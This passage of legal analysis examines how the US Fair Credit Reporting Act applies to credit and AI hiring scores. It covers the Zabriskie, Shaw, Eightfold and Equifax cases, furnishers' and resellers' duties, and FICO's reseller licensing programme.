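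The majority's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "purpose", but it makes coverage depend on the producer's business reasons. Two companies could send a lender the same false statement about the same person, and only the one in the business of selling such statements would have to investigate a complaint.

### An accurate report that software misread

The ambiguous code came from the bureaus, but suing a bureau might not have helped the Zabriskies. Three other men who had made short sales sued Experian and also lost. In *Shaw v. Experian* (2018), the Ninth Circuit found that Experian had reported the sales accurately.

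Experian recorded each short sale with two codes, 9, which Fannie Mae misread, and 68, which according to Experian's manual means that the borrower has legally settled the account for less than the full balance. Foreclosures had different codes, 8 and 94, and according to the manual could never appear with a 9. Fannie Mae conceded that it had known its rule matched accounts that weren't foreclosures.

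Under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, a person who sues a bureau over its accuracy procedures or its handling of a dispute must first show that the report was inaccurate. A report is inaccurate if it is plainly wrong, or misleading enough to be expected to harm credit decisions. The judges held that codes 9 and 68 together described a short sale and were neither plainly wrong nor misleading to that degree. They attributed the false foreclosures to how Fannie Mae handled the codes.

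The plaintiffs also argued that Experian knew about the misreading and should have acted. The court replied that Experian had about 15,000 subscribers, and that the Act did not require it to change its coding just because one of them disregarded the manual. That seems a reasonable limit on what a producer owes, but less so when the subscriber is Fannie Mae, whose software many lenders use.

Together, the rulings leave a gap, because Experian was an agency whose reports were accurate, while Fannie Mae, whose findings were false, was not an agency. The plaintiffs in *Shaw* had also sued two banks, Wells Fargo and CitiMortgage, but the parties agreed to drop those claims before the court ruled on them. A lender that refuses a loan because of a consumer report must tell the applicant so, but the Act does not generally make the lender responsible for the report's accuracy.

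The misreading affected the three men differently. John Shaw got his loan because his bank used Freddie Mac's software, which recognised the short sale. A lender refused Raymond Rydman a mortgage in 2013, and he got one the next year from a lender that did not use Desktop Underwriter. He estimated that the delay cost him about $55,000. Kenneth Coke's bank ran his application through Desktop Underwriter and saw a possible foreclosure. The bank made the loan after realising that Experian had coded a short sale, but Coke said he paid a higher interest rate.

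None of the three could have found the mistake by reading his own file. The copies Experian sent them correctly described the accounts as "Paid in settlement" and did not show the 9. The court held that Experian did not have to disclose the code, or that Fannie Mae was misreading it. The right to inspect and dispute a file helps little when the file is correct and the error arises in the next company's software. Shaw learned of the problem by running his own information through Desktop Underwriter, which few borrowers would think to do.

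Several companies knew of the fault, but the repair was slow. Borrowers began complaining to Experian in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 various sources told Experian that Fannie Mae's software was the cause, and Experian raised the matter with Fannie Mae, but neither changed its coding. The bureaus approved a new code for short sales in early 2013. Late that year Fannie Mae reprogrammed Desktop Underwriter to recognise short sales from the remarks and to let lenders override a false foreclosure. Both appeal rulings came years later.

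### Sellers of software and companies that forbid a use

The *Zabriskie* majority decided only the question of purpose, so it left open whether a company "assembles or evaluates" information when its customers run its software. In its 2011 guidance, *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the FTC had said that a company does not become an agency by selling software that the buyer uses to process credit reports, because the buyer does the assembling and evaluating. A court can depart from this exemption because it is the FTC's interpretation and not part of the statute.

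The guidance drew on a 1997 staff letter that, as Judge Lasnik noted, assumed the seller would have no further connection with the information. He thought Fannie Mae's position was quite different. Lenders reached Desktop Underwriter through Fannie Mae's website or another company's loan system, and the processing took place on Fannie Mae's network. Bureaus paid Fannie Mae a dollar for each report. The licence described Fannie Mae as the lender's agent in obtaining and evaluating credit data. Lasnik compared Fannie Mae to a company that takes a measurement itself and sends the customer the result with a recommendation, instead of selling the customer a laser measure.

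Many AI vendors, like Fannie Mae, run their software on their own machines. Cobbe and colleagues observed that software components are now often services of this kind. If a court applied the 1997 assumption, an employer that installed a scoring model on its own computers and used it only on its own applications would be doing the evaluating. If a vendor instead received the applications and returned scores, the vendor would be evaluating them for the employer, even if the model and the scores were identical.

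A company can also stay outside the Act by forbidding the uses that the Act covers. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Thomson Reuters was not an agency because it did not intend its information to serve as consumer reports. The Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in *Zabriskie*, but Lasnik pointed out that Thomson Reuters had prohibited subscribers from using its product for credit inquiries or employment checks and had taken measures to stop them. Fannie Mae, by contrast, knew that lenders used its findings in loan decisions and had not tried to prevent it.

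*Kidd* could protect the supplier of a general-purpose language model if the supplier's terms ban using the model for hiring decisions and the supplier enforces the ban. *Kidd* would not help a vendor that advertises its scores to recruiters. A hiring agent that an employer builds and runs for itself probably falls outside the definition because the employer does not furnish its shortlist to a third party.

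### The 2024 guidance on hiring scores

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that also enforces the Act, addressed AI vendors in its 2024 guidance on "algorithmic scores" for hiring and promotion. Under the guidance, a vendor could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects data about people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it produces scores using data that didn't come from the employer receiving the scores, such as data from public sources or other employers. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, the law firm and non-profit behind the lawsuit against Eightfold AI, quote this part of the guidance in their complaint.

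The second passage fits reasonably well with the FTC's exemption, since a vendor that adds outside data does more than process what its customer supplied. The first is much broader, because it could apply to a vendor that scores only the employer's own applications, if it had trained the model on information about other people. Both passages concern only the first part of the definition, and to meet it a vendor would still need the purpose of furnishing consumer reports.

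The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw, which describes applicants' protection under the Act as a legal grey area. The withdrawal did not change the statute, and courts can still adopt the same reading, but vendors no longer have a current federal statement that it is correct.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, asking the court to treat its match score as a consumer report. Their complaint closely follows the Act's definitions. Eightfold allegedly *assembles* information from applicants, employers and websites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and *evaluates* it with a language model. It allegedly sells the results to more than a hundred customers for use in hiring, which would meet the *purpose* requirement. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that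 the score itself fits the Act because it incorporates inferences about applicants' behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, and so goes far beyond the contents of a CV.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the Act does not apply to its software, which employers build into their own systems for internal use and which analyses information that applicants provide. In a statement quoted in the National Law Review, Eightfold said its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

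The two sides therefore disagree about whether Eightfold adds information from the web to an applicant's file, as well as about the law. If it does, it looks less like the software seller in the FTC's guidance. If it uses only what applicants and employers supply, its position is stronger, though the plaintiffs could still argue that producing a score is "evaluating".

*Zabriskie* is likely to matter because Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to a federal court that must follow the Ninth Circuit's published decisions. But the decision may help Eightfold less than it helped Fannie Mae, which could say that it analysed borrowers to decide on its own purchases. Eightfold does not hire the applicants it scores, and it is harder to see what purpose its scores have other than to inform its customers' decisions. Its better argument is probably that the employers do the evaluating,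 an issue the *Zabriskie* majority did not decide.

A vendor that presents itself as an extension of the employer may, however, expose itself to discrimination claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court accepted that a vendor could be its customers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a legal commentary from February 2026, describes another possible defence. The Act exempts information solely about the reporting company's own transactions or experiences with the person, such as a former employer's account of how someone performed. A score that combines a CV with a model's inferences from other people's careers fits this exemption poorly, because it draws on more than the company's own dealings with the person.

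The question was still open on 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). A ruling for the plaintiffs would give applicants rights to notice and correction whether or not a vendor's scores were discriminatory.

If the plaintiffs show that Eightfold broke the law wilfully, meaning knowingly or recklessly, the Act provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim at least $100 million. In *Shaw*, the Ninth Circuit said that a company is not reckless if it adopts one of several reasonable readings of an unclear law. The court counted an informal CFPB memo in Experian's favour even though the CFPB had later more or less withdrawn it. Eightfold can cite the FTC's exemption for software sellers in its defence, while the plaintiffs can rely on the CFPB's 2024 guidance, though probably with less force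 for applicants whom Eightfold scored after May 2025.

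## Duties of accuracy on data suppliers and score producers

Even where the FCRA clearly applies, an error can harm someone without any company breaking the law. In the mortgage example, the Act mostly requires the bank and the credit bureau to take care over accuracy, which they can do and still make mistakes.

### What a data supplier owes before anyone complains

Section 1681s-2(a) forbids a furnisher to report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate. A furnisher has reasonable cause only if it knows something specific that would give a reasonable person substantial doubts, and a customer's allegation is not enough by itself. A furnisher that clearly gives customers an address for reporting mistakes is exempt from this rule, but it must stop reporting an item if a customer notifies it at that address that the item is wrong and the item is in fact wrong.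 Furnishers that regularly report must also promptly send the agencies a correction when they discover a mistake of their own.

The bank believed its ledger was correct, so it broke none of these rules when it reported the late payment. Because the duty depends on what the supplier knows, it does little to address errors that nobody has noticed.

The federal Furnisher Rule, in force since July 2010, requires furnishers to have reasonable written policies and procedures for the "accuracy and integrity" of what they report. Information is accurate if it identifies the right person and correctly describes the account's terms, who is liable for it and how the customer has behaved. It has integrity if the furnisher's records support it when it is reported, if it includes certain details whose absence would probably mislead a lender, such as the credit limit, and if its form is designed to minimise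 the chance of errors when it appears in a consumer report.

The false late payment is inaccurate, but it passes the first test of integrity because the bank's records support it. The last test of integrity comes closest in these rules to a duty to prevent misreadings, but it covers only how an item appears in the report. A furnisher could fully meet it and a lender's software could still misread the code, as Fannie Mae's did with the Zabriskies' short sale.

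People cannot sue a furnisher for breaking any of these rules. They can dispute the item through an agency, and then sue if the furnisher fails to investigate properly. A furnisher that corrects an item within 30 days of a dispute generally owes nothing for the harm it did before then, however many people it misreported. Albanese (2021) calls this a "free pass" in *Big Data & Big Errors*. Albanese, a lawyer who represents consumers, concludes that furnishers have little reason to report accurately the first time.

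One argument for the exemption is that banks report to the bureaus voluntarily, and some might report less if every wrong entry could lead to a lawsuit, which would leave lenders with less information about borrowers. But the exemption works only if regulators act against careless furnishers. In 2017 the CFPB sued Navient, a student loan company, for allegedly reporting thousands of disabled borrowers as having defaulted when they had not. Federal enforcement has since shrunk. The CFPB received a record number of complaints about credit reporting in 2025, yet it largely suspended new enforcement in the field, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). It also halted all enforcement and supervision of companies that aren't banks, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*. Those companies include many student loan companies and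 debt collectors.

### Five million student borrowers

A furnisher's mistake can affect as many people as a fault in scoring software. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress suspended payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. Under the same law, furnishers were to report each suspended payment as if the borrower had made it on schedule. In May, Great Lakes Educational Loan Services, which managed such loans, instead reported that millions of borrowers had a deferment, meaning that they had chosen to stop paying. Credit scores dropped for as many as five million people, according to Albanese.

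Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so their bank statements would not have exposed the mistake. The reports were wrong because they did not treat suspended payments the way Congress had required. Finding the error meant comparing the codes in the data with the new law, which Great Lakes was best placed to do. A credit bureau might also have noticed that millions of accounts from one sender had changed status in the same month, a pattern no borrower could see.

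A year later, Albanese found no sign that any federal or state regulator had brought an enforcement action over the episode or over similar errors by other loan contractors. Those other errors had damaged borrowers' credit in tens of thousands more cases.

### Reasonable procedures

Agencies have a stricter duty. Under section 1681e(b), an agency that prepares a consumer report must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. The duty applies even if the agency does not know of an error, and people can sue an agency that breaches it.

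The words "reasonable procedures" make the duty of "maximum possible accuracy" a standard of care rather than a guarantee. In *Hafez v. Equifax Information Services, LLC*, a federal judge in New Jersey (Wigenton, 2021) wrote that to win a negligence claim under this section, a person must show that the report was inaccurate, that the inaccuracy came from the agency's failure to follow reasonable procedures, and that it caused the person an injury. The plaintiffs in *Shaw* could not show inaccuracy.

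An agency that took proper care is therefore not liable for a wrong report. The mortgage applicant probably could not show that her bureau was careless, because the late payment was one entry among millions, came from an established bank and had nothing odd about it. Unless the bank or the bureau later mishandles her dispute, she could lose the house because of the error, and neither would have to compensate her.

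The duty is stronger when an easy check would have prevented the error. TransUnion used to offer lenders an alert for customers whose names matched a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing the alert. Comparing dates of birth as well would have ruled out many false matches, and a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken section 1681e(b).

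Ramirez had sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of them could not claim damages for the inaccuracy, because only people who have suffered a concrete injury can sue in federal court. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages, because the Court considered their injury similar to defamation. No business had received a report on the other 6,332 during the period at issue, and the Court compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer left in a desk drawer.

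Lawsuits over accuracy must therefore usually wait until the error has reached someone else. A person facing an imminent and substantial risk can in principle seek an injunction, a court order to act or to stop acting, but private parties cannot get one under section 1681e(b), as *Grauman v. Equifax Information Services* (Vitaliano, 2021) noted three weeks after the Supreme Court's decision. Until the error reaches someone else, the person can dispute the entry but cannot make the agency improve its procedures.

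A footnote in *Ramirez* could matter when scores pass between AI systems without a human reading them. The plaintiffs had argued that TransUnion published the alerts to the companies that printed its letters. The Court said they had raised this argument too late, and added that defamation generally requires evidence that somebody actually read the document rather than merely processed it. If an AI hiring agent rejects an applicant because of a false score that no human reads, the applicant can still point to the lost job as an injury, but an applicant hired despite the false score might have no case.

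### Equifax's fixed date

In 2022 Equifax sent lenders wrong scores, although the files behind them were unaffected. A bureau's software turns each file into *attributes*, such as the number of months since the last late payment, and then runs a scoring model on them. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022. After that, some attributes were calculated from a fixed date instead of the current date.

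Suppose a borrower last missed a payment in March 2020 and the fixed date was a year behind. The software would count 12 months since the missed payment instead of 24, and the model would rate her as a greater risk. FICO's model could work as designed and still return the wrong score. Equifax also sold attributes directly to companies that calculated their own scores from them, so those scores may have been wrong too.

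The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. Programmers often use a fixed date in tests so that results don't change from day to day, and a test with the same fixed date would not have revealed the mistake. Rescoring a sample of the previous day's applicants after the change probably would have revealed it.

Sources differ on when the error ended. Equifax's public web page, *Credit Scores*, dates the repair to 6 April. According to the CFPB and a later Equifax statement, the error lasted until 8 April. Manins (2026) quotes the statement in *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*.

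Estimates of its size differ because they count different things:

- About 12% of the scores that Equifax released in those weeks may have been wrong, according to an alert from Freddie Mac that KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* describes.
- Fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by 25 points or more, according to Equifax.
- More than 600,000 people had scores that were at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 had scores at least 25 points too low, according to the CFPB, which used Equifax's own analysis.
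- About four million people had some difference in a score or attribute that Equifax reported to a third party, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

These figures are compatible because, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, some scores moved by more than 20 points in either direction. If fewer than 300,000 scores moved by 25 points or more and 139,000 of those fell, then up to about 160,000 rose. Some of the borrowers whose scores rose presumably got loans or interest rates they would not otherwise have got.

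Equifax's early analysis indicated that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. That is plausible for approvals and refusals, since a modest error matters only to people near the cut-off. But lenders often set interest rates in bands, so an error can also change a borrower's rate by moving the score across any of several thresholds. Nydia Jenkins of Florida, who filed the *Jenkins v. Equifax Complaint* (2022), said a lender preapproved her in January 2022 for a car loan at $350 a month. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit* (2023), she paid $504 a month after Equifax reported a score 130 points lower. She and six other plaintiffs alleged errors of 26 to 170 points.

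### How the news reached lenders and borrowers

Freddie Mac alerted mortgage lenders on 1 June, about eight weeks after the repair. By then many of the affected loans had presumably closed. The first press reports had appeared a few days before the alert, and Equifax posted a statement on its website on 2 August, according to Fortune (2022).

Equifax gave lenders updated scores. It advised people who had applied for credit in those weeks to contact their lender if they thought the error might have affected the decision. This advice was hard to follow because a borrower would have to know that the lender had used an Equifax score, and her file would not show the error.

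In 2022 Equifax simulated what the affected scores and attributes would have been without the error and compared them with what it had reported. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that analysis to define who can claim. A producer that keeps the inputs to its scores can evidently work out which scores were wrong, even when the people scored have no way of knowing.

In January 2025 the CFPB found that Equifax had broken section 1681e(b) by failing to use reasonable and adequate procedures when it updated the code. It also found that the error was an unfair practice, because people could not have avoided it and nobody benefits from upgrades without proper safeguards. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty also covered failures in how Equifax handled disputes, according to the CFPB's summary of the case.

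According to the order, a second coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. Fixing software prevents new errors, but someone still has to find and remove the wrong data it has already produced.

### Whether the duty covers scores

Jenkins and the other plaintiffs also relied on section 1681e(b). In February 2023 Equifax asked the court to dismiss their case, arguing that the Act distinguishes between credit reports and credit scores. According to National Mortgage Professional, the company described scores as statements of "professional judgment" about a person's creditworthiness. Manins (2023) reported in *Equifax Asks Ga. Judge To End Credit Scores Class Action* that Equifax made the argument again in May.

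The argument has some force when the complaint is that a model gives a factor too much weight. It is much weaker here, because nobody had made a professional judgement that the software should use the wrong date. The number lenders received was not the opinion of FICO, Equifax or anyone else.

In September 2023, Judge Leigh Martin May allowed the claim of a wilful violation to proceed. Equifax had argued that it could reasonably read the section as not covering scores. Under the reasoning in *Shaw*, that would have meant it was not reckless. According to Maatman, Riley and McCormack, in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, May answered that the cases Equifax cited concerned correctly reported scores that had allegedly misled someone, whereas these plaintiffs alleged that the calculation itself was wrong. Maatman and colleagues conclude that the Act clearly covers such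 errors, which goes somewhat further than the ruling, since May only let the claim continue.

Equifax had also argued that it was not reckless because it was already replacing its old technology. May took the replacement as a sign that Equifax knew the system was antiquated. That inference is uncomfortable because it uses a company's efforts to improve as evidence against it, but a company that knows its software is unreliable has more reason to check changes to it.

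May dismissed the plaintiffs' separate negligence claim under Georgia law because they could not show that Equifax owed them a duty of care. In Georgia, the foreseeability of harm does not create such a duty. This makes the definition of an agency more important, because an AI vendor that falls outside the FCRA may also owe no duty under ordinary negligence law to the people it scores.

May also dismissed the plaintiffs' request for an injunction, holding that the Act does not give private parties a general power to obtain one. Among other things, the plaintiffs wanted Equifax to send each affected person a correction notice stating what it had misreported and to whom.

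### The proposed settlement

The parties filed a $100 million settlement on 12 August 2026, and Judge May gave it preliminary approval five days later. It is the largest settlement in FCRA history, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Equifax denies breaking the law. People can submit claims until 28 December 2026, according to Levine's *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement* (2026). The court will consider final approval on 22 January 2027.

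The fund is $25 for each of the four million people, before lawyers' fees and other costs. If the plaintiffs had proved a wilful violation against all of them, the statutory minimum of $100 each would have totalled $400 million. Levine estimates that each claimant will receive $95 to $280. Even with no deductions, the fund could pay each claimant $95 only if no more than about 26% of the class filed claims, and $280 only if no more than about 9% did.

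Everyone with a valid claim will receive an equal share, and the class includes anyone whose score or attribute differed because of the error, in either direction. Someone paying $154 more each month for a car would receive the same amount as someone whose score rose by two points. Equal shares avoid millions of inquiries into what each lender would have done without the error, but they are poor compensation for a serious loss. A person with such a loss could opt out and sue separately.

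If May approves the settlement, the case will end without a final decision on whether section 1681e(b) covers scores.

### When a score is inaccurate

The settlement defines a miscalculated score as one that differs from what it would have been without the fault. This definition is workable because anyone with the right inputs and software version can check whether a score meets it. The federal appeals court in New York asks whether disputed information is "objectively and readily verifiable", according to LexBlog, and a miscalculated credit score should meet that test. A language model's score may be harder to check, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

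Two lawsuits from the pandemic instead alleged that a scoring model had worked as designed but treated people unfairly. Alia Hafez said that Navient had reported her suspended student loans as in "forbearance" instead of current, and that her credit score had fallen by 97 points. She sued Equifax, TransUnion and VantageScore, arguing that the VantageScore model should not have counted suspended payments against her. Judge Wigenton dismissed the case in April 2021 because Hafez had not adequately alleged an inaccuracy, but allowed her to file a new complaint. Data suppliers did not have to report a loan as current if it was already delinquent before the relief began, and Hafez had not said whether hers was.

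In April 2020 Wells Fargo suspended Scott Grauman's mortgage payments until July, but he kept making them on time. When his credit score fell by 16 points, he blamed the bank's report of the suspension. He sued Equifax and VantageScore, arguing that the scoring model should have treated pandemic relief as neutral.

Vitaliano dismissed the case in July 2021 without deciding whether the score was inaccurate. Grauman had not alleged that Equifax had sent his report to anyone, so under *Ramirez* he had no concrete injury. Before *Ramirez*, many courts had accepted a lower score as an injury in itself, as Wigenton did in April. In another complaint, *Grauman v. Equifax Information Services LLC*, Grauman alleged that Equifax had sent the report to Wells Fargo in January 2021. That complaint also gave the two scores, 832 and 816, both high enough that few lenders would treat him differently.

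Grauman's argument could still be right about the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of defaulting, and 100 of them default. The fact that the other 900 repaid doesn't show that their scores were inaccurate, because the model predicted that 900 would repay. But suppose 200 of the 1,000 had accepted pandemic relief, and only 4 of them defaulted, compared with 96 of the other 800. The model would still have predicted the total correctly, but it would have overstated the risk of the borrowers who accepted relief by a factor of five.

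This error appears only in the repayment records of many people, which the borrower does not have, so nobody could find it by inspecting one person's file or recalculating one score. Section 1681e(b) also fits the error poorly, because the section concerns the accuracy of information about an individual.

One practical objection to treating poor prediction as inaccuracy is that a borrower whose scores from two models differed could sue over the lower one, and courts would have to decide which model was better designed. This objection is weaker against a rule requiring producers to test their models for group errors before selling scores, because no individual would have to prove that their own score was wrong. Hiring scores would be hard to test this way, because employers rarely learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

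## Companies that pass scores on, and the record of where a score came from

When Equifax miscalculated scores in 2022, many mortgage lenders received them through a reseller, which had neither collected the data nor run the model. The FCRA gives resellers lighter duties than bureaus, presumably because a company cannot easily check data it didn't collect. That reasoning applies only to some errors, and it has become weaker since October 2025, when FICO started licensing resellers to calculate scores.

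### How a reseller builds the merged report

Section 1681a(u) of the U.S. Code defines a reseller as a consumer reporting agency, so a reseller must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy even though it keeps no database for producing new reports. The definition applies only "to the extent of such activities", so a company that merges reports and also does other work is a reseller only for the merging.

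According to an opinion letter that FindLaw reproduces, a lender that uses its own computers and purchased software to merge the files does not necessarily become an agency, because it may be using the result only for itself.

Once the reseller has the three bureaus' files, its software looks for entries that describe the same account, so that a car loan in all three files appears once. If the bureaus disagree about an account, the software could be set to print every version or to keep only the most damaging one. With the second setting, the mortgage applicant's card would appear as late even though two of the three bureaus reported it correctly.

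The reseller does not merge the three scores. Lenders usually take the middle one, which gives the applicant some protection against an error in one score. If her scores should be 690, 700 and 710, and an error takes 30 points off any one of them, the middle score will still be at least 690, above a cut-off of 680.

Regulators may remove this protection to save money. In September 2026 Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said he was studying whether to use a single credit report (Jackson, Acharya and Gillison, *US regulator says credit scoring firm FICO increasing prices for borrowers*). By October the industry expected him to announce a move to two reports (Sexton, 2026, *FHFA’s Pulte expected to announce move to bi-merge credit checks*). Pulte then withdrew from the MBA Annual event (Baynes, 2026, *Pulte bows out of hotly anticipated MBA Annual appearance*).

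When an applicant has only two scores, lenders usually take the lower. If they did this for every applicant, with two of the three bureaus chosen at random, they would use the score with the 30-point error two times in three. With a single report they would use it one time in three, but would have no second file to compare it with.

### Identifying the end user

Before a reseller obtains a report, section 1681e(e) requires it to tell the bureau who the end user will be and each purpose for which that user will receive the report. The reseller must also have reasonable procedures to ensure that it resells reports only for purposes the Act allows. If it sells to a mortgage broker who will pass the report to a lender, it must require the broker to identify the lender, certify the purpose and certify that nobody will use the report for anything else. The reseller must make reasonable efforts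 to verify these statements before the sale.

The person scored benefits from this too. When someone requests their file, section 1681g(a)(3) requires the bureau to tell them who obtained a report on them in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. The bureau must include the end users that resellers identified, so the mortgage applicant can see the lender's name and not just the name of a reseller she has never heard of.

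A score is harder to track after it reaches the lender. FICO lists mortgage insurers, investors and rating agencies among those who later receive it. Resellers try to control this sharing by contract. The terms of one reseller, Advantage Credit (2026), include a "Secondary Use Policy" and separate requirements from several data suppliers. Outside supervision may be limited. In February 2026 the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, urged California's financial regulator to include mortgage resellers in any rule requiring agencies to register.

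### When a person disputes an item

Section 1681i(f) of the U.S. Code exempts resellers from the ordinary duty to investigate disputes. Instead, a reseller has five business days from receiving a dispute to decide, free of charge, whether the item is incomplete or inaccurate because of something the reseller did or failed to do. If so, it must correct or delete the item within 20 days of receiving the dispute. If not, it must use the same five business days to send the dispute and all the relevant information the person supplied to each agency that provided the item.

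The bureau then investigates, normally within 30 days, and sends the result to the reseller within five business days of finishing. The reseller must pass it on to the person "immediately". A dispute sent through a reseller can take about 44 days, a week longer than one sent directly to the bureau. That could be too long for someone whose contract to buy a house has a deadline.

The reseller also decides whether it is at fault, and a wrong decision can be hard to discover. Suppose its software lists the applicant's car loan twice, which overstates her debt. If the reseller wrongly concludes that the duplicate came from a bureau, it forwards the dispute. The bureau checks its file, finds one loan and replies that its information is correct. The applicant then receives a letter confirming the loan, while the merged report still lists it twice. The Act allows a reseller to investigate disputes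 itself but does not require it to.

### What a reseller can detect

A reseller can find a bad merge by comparing the finished report with the three files that went into it. To find a stale copy, such as a report from 3 March that lacks a correction the bureau made on 10 March, it has to request the file again. Since the stale report matched the bureau's file on the day the reseller made it, the reseller could argue that the error did not result from its own act or omission.

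A false entry is harder to identify. The reseller can see that one bureau shows a late payment and the other two do not, but it needs the bank's ledger to tell which is right.

A wrong score is even harder to recognise from one report. An Equifax score 30 points below the other two bureaus' scores could come from a software fault or from differences between the files or the models. Resellers that passed on the faulty scores in 2022 depended on Equifax to explain what had happened. In a notice to them that August, Equifax (2022) apologised and invited lenders to request reimbursement for "loan level pricing adjustments", the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge on riskier loans. It said it would ask lenders how the error had affected them and what they were doing for affected borrowers.

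But a reseller that handles many applications can notice a fault that no single report would reveal. Suppose the gap between an applicant's Equifax score and the average of the other two normally has a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap over 2,500 applicants would then have a standard deviation of only half a point. If a fault took 15 points off 12% of Equifax scores, the average gap would shift by 1.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the real errors in 2022 raised scores, so a reseller would need to watch the spread of the gaps as well as their average.

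No bureau can easily make this comparison, because each calculates only its own scores. The Act does not specifically require resellers to make it, but does not prevent them either. The definition of a reseller rules out only a database used to produce new reports, and statistics on past scores could serve a different purpose.

### What a person can learn about a score's origin

Under section 1681g(a), an agency must disclose on request "the sources of the information" in a person's file, except sources used only in reports based on interviews. When data passes through several companies, it is somewhat unclear which of them count as "sources." The mortgage applicant needs the bank's name to get the payment record corrected, and the bureau's name to know which file contains the error.

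The section that gives people the right to see their files excludes "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". In the case against Eightfold, even if the court holds that the company is a consumer reporting agency, the company could argue that it must show applicants the data behind a match score but not the score. Applicants might still get the score from the employer, which must give them a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them based on that report.

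People have a separate right to their credit scores under section 1681g(f), although the agency can charge a reasonable fee. The agency must provide:

- the current score, or the most recent one it calculated for a credit purpose
- the range of possible scores under the model
- up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance, plus the number of credit inquiries if that was also a key factor
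- the date on which the score was created
- the name of whoever provided the score or the credit file behind it.

This information would help the applicant find the false late payment, because late payments would probably be among the key factors. It would be less useful for finding a software fault. The section does not require the agency to name the model or its version, and the score range may not identify the model, since VantageScore 4.0 and FICO's newer model, FICO Score 10T, both run from 300 to 850. Lenders will soon have to distinguish between more versions. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tentatively plan to pilot 10T in December 2027 and bring it into general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO will be retired.

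The agency also does not have to keep old scores, so a person who asks months later may get a different score from the one the lender saw.

The right also excludes ratings from underwriting software that considers factors besides credit information, such as the size of the down payment. Desktop Underwriter's recommendation is one such rating. The Zabriskies could have asked a bureau for the date, range and key factors of their credit scores, but they had no right under section 1681g(f) to the same details about the "Refer with Caution" result that kept them from refinancing.

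### Why lenders do not answer for scores they disclose

Mortgage lenders also pass scores on to applicants. Under section 1681g(g), a lender that uses a credit score for a home loan must, as soon as reasonably practicable, give the applicant a copy of the score details it received from the agency. The lender only has to provide the copy, and has no liability "under this subsection" for the content of the information or for anything the agency left out.

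The protection makes sense because most lenders can't check a score, and a lender that feared being sued over a score's contents would have reason to disclose as little as possible. Congress also wanted applicants to see their scores, and the same section voids any contract term that forbids a lender or an agency from disclosing a credit score.

The protection covers only the lender's act of giving the applicant the information, not its decision to rely on the score, and the words "under this subsection" leave its duties under other laws intact. It doesn't protect the reseller or the bureau. But an applicant can't hold the lender responsible for a wrong score simply because the lender sent it to her.

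### FICO lets resellers calculate scores

Under the Mortgage Direct License Program, which FICO (2025) announced on 1 October 2025, resellers can install FICO's software and calculate the scores themselves. They still have to buy a credit report from each bureau, as Inman's *Cotality and Ascend Licensed to Generate FICO Scores for Lenders* (2025) explains, but they no longer pay the bureaus an extra fee for the score.

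Six resellers had signed up by 2026, and FICO says together they handle more than half of the reseller market. FICO (2026) announced in August that another, Informative Research, had joined. A reseller that has signed a contract may not yet be producing scores, and FICO advises lenders to ask their reseller when it will start. Some resellers, FICO says, will generate scores through a platform owned by another company, MeridianLink, which adds one more place where something could go wrong.

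The programme began as a dispute about cost. One option was a fee of $4.95 per score, plus $33 per score if the borrower's loan closed. For a borrower with three scores, that came to about $114 if the loan closed and $15 if it did not, compared with $30 at the flat price of $10 per score. The closing fee also gave FICO a financial interest in whether loans closed.

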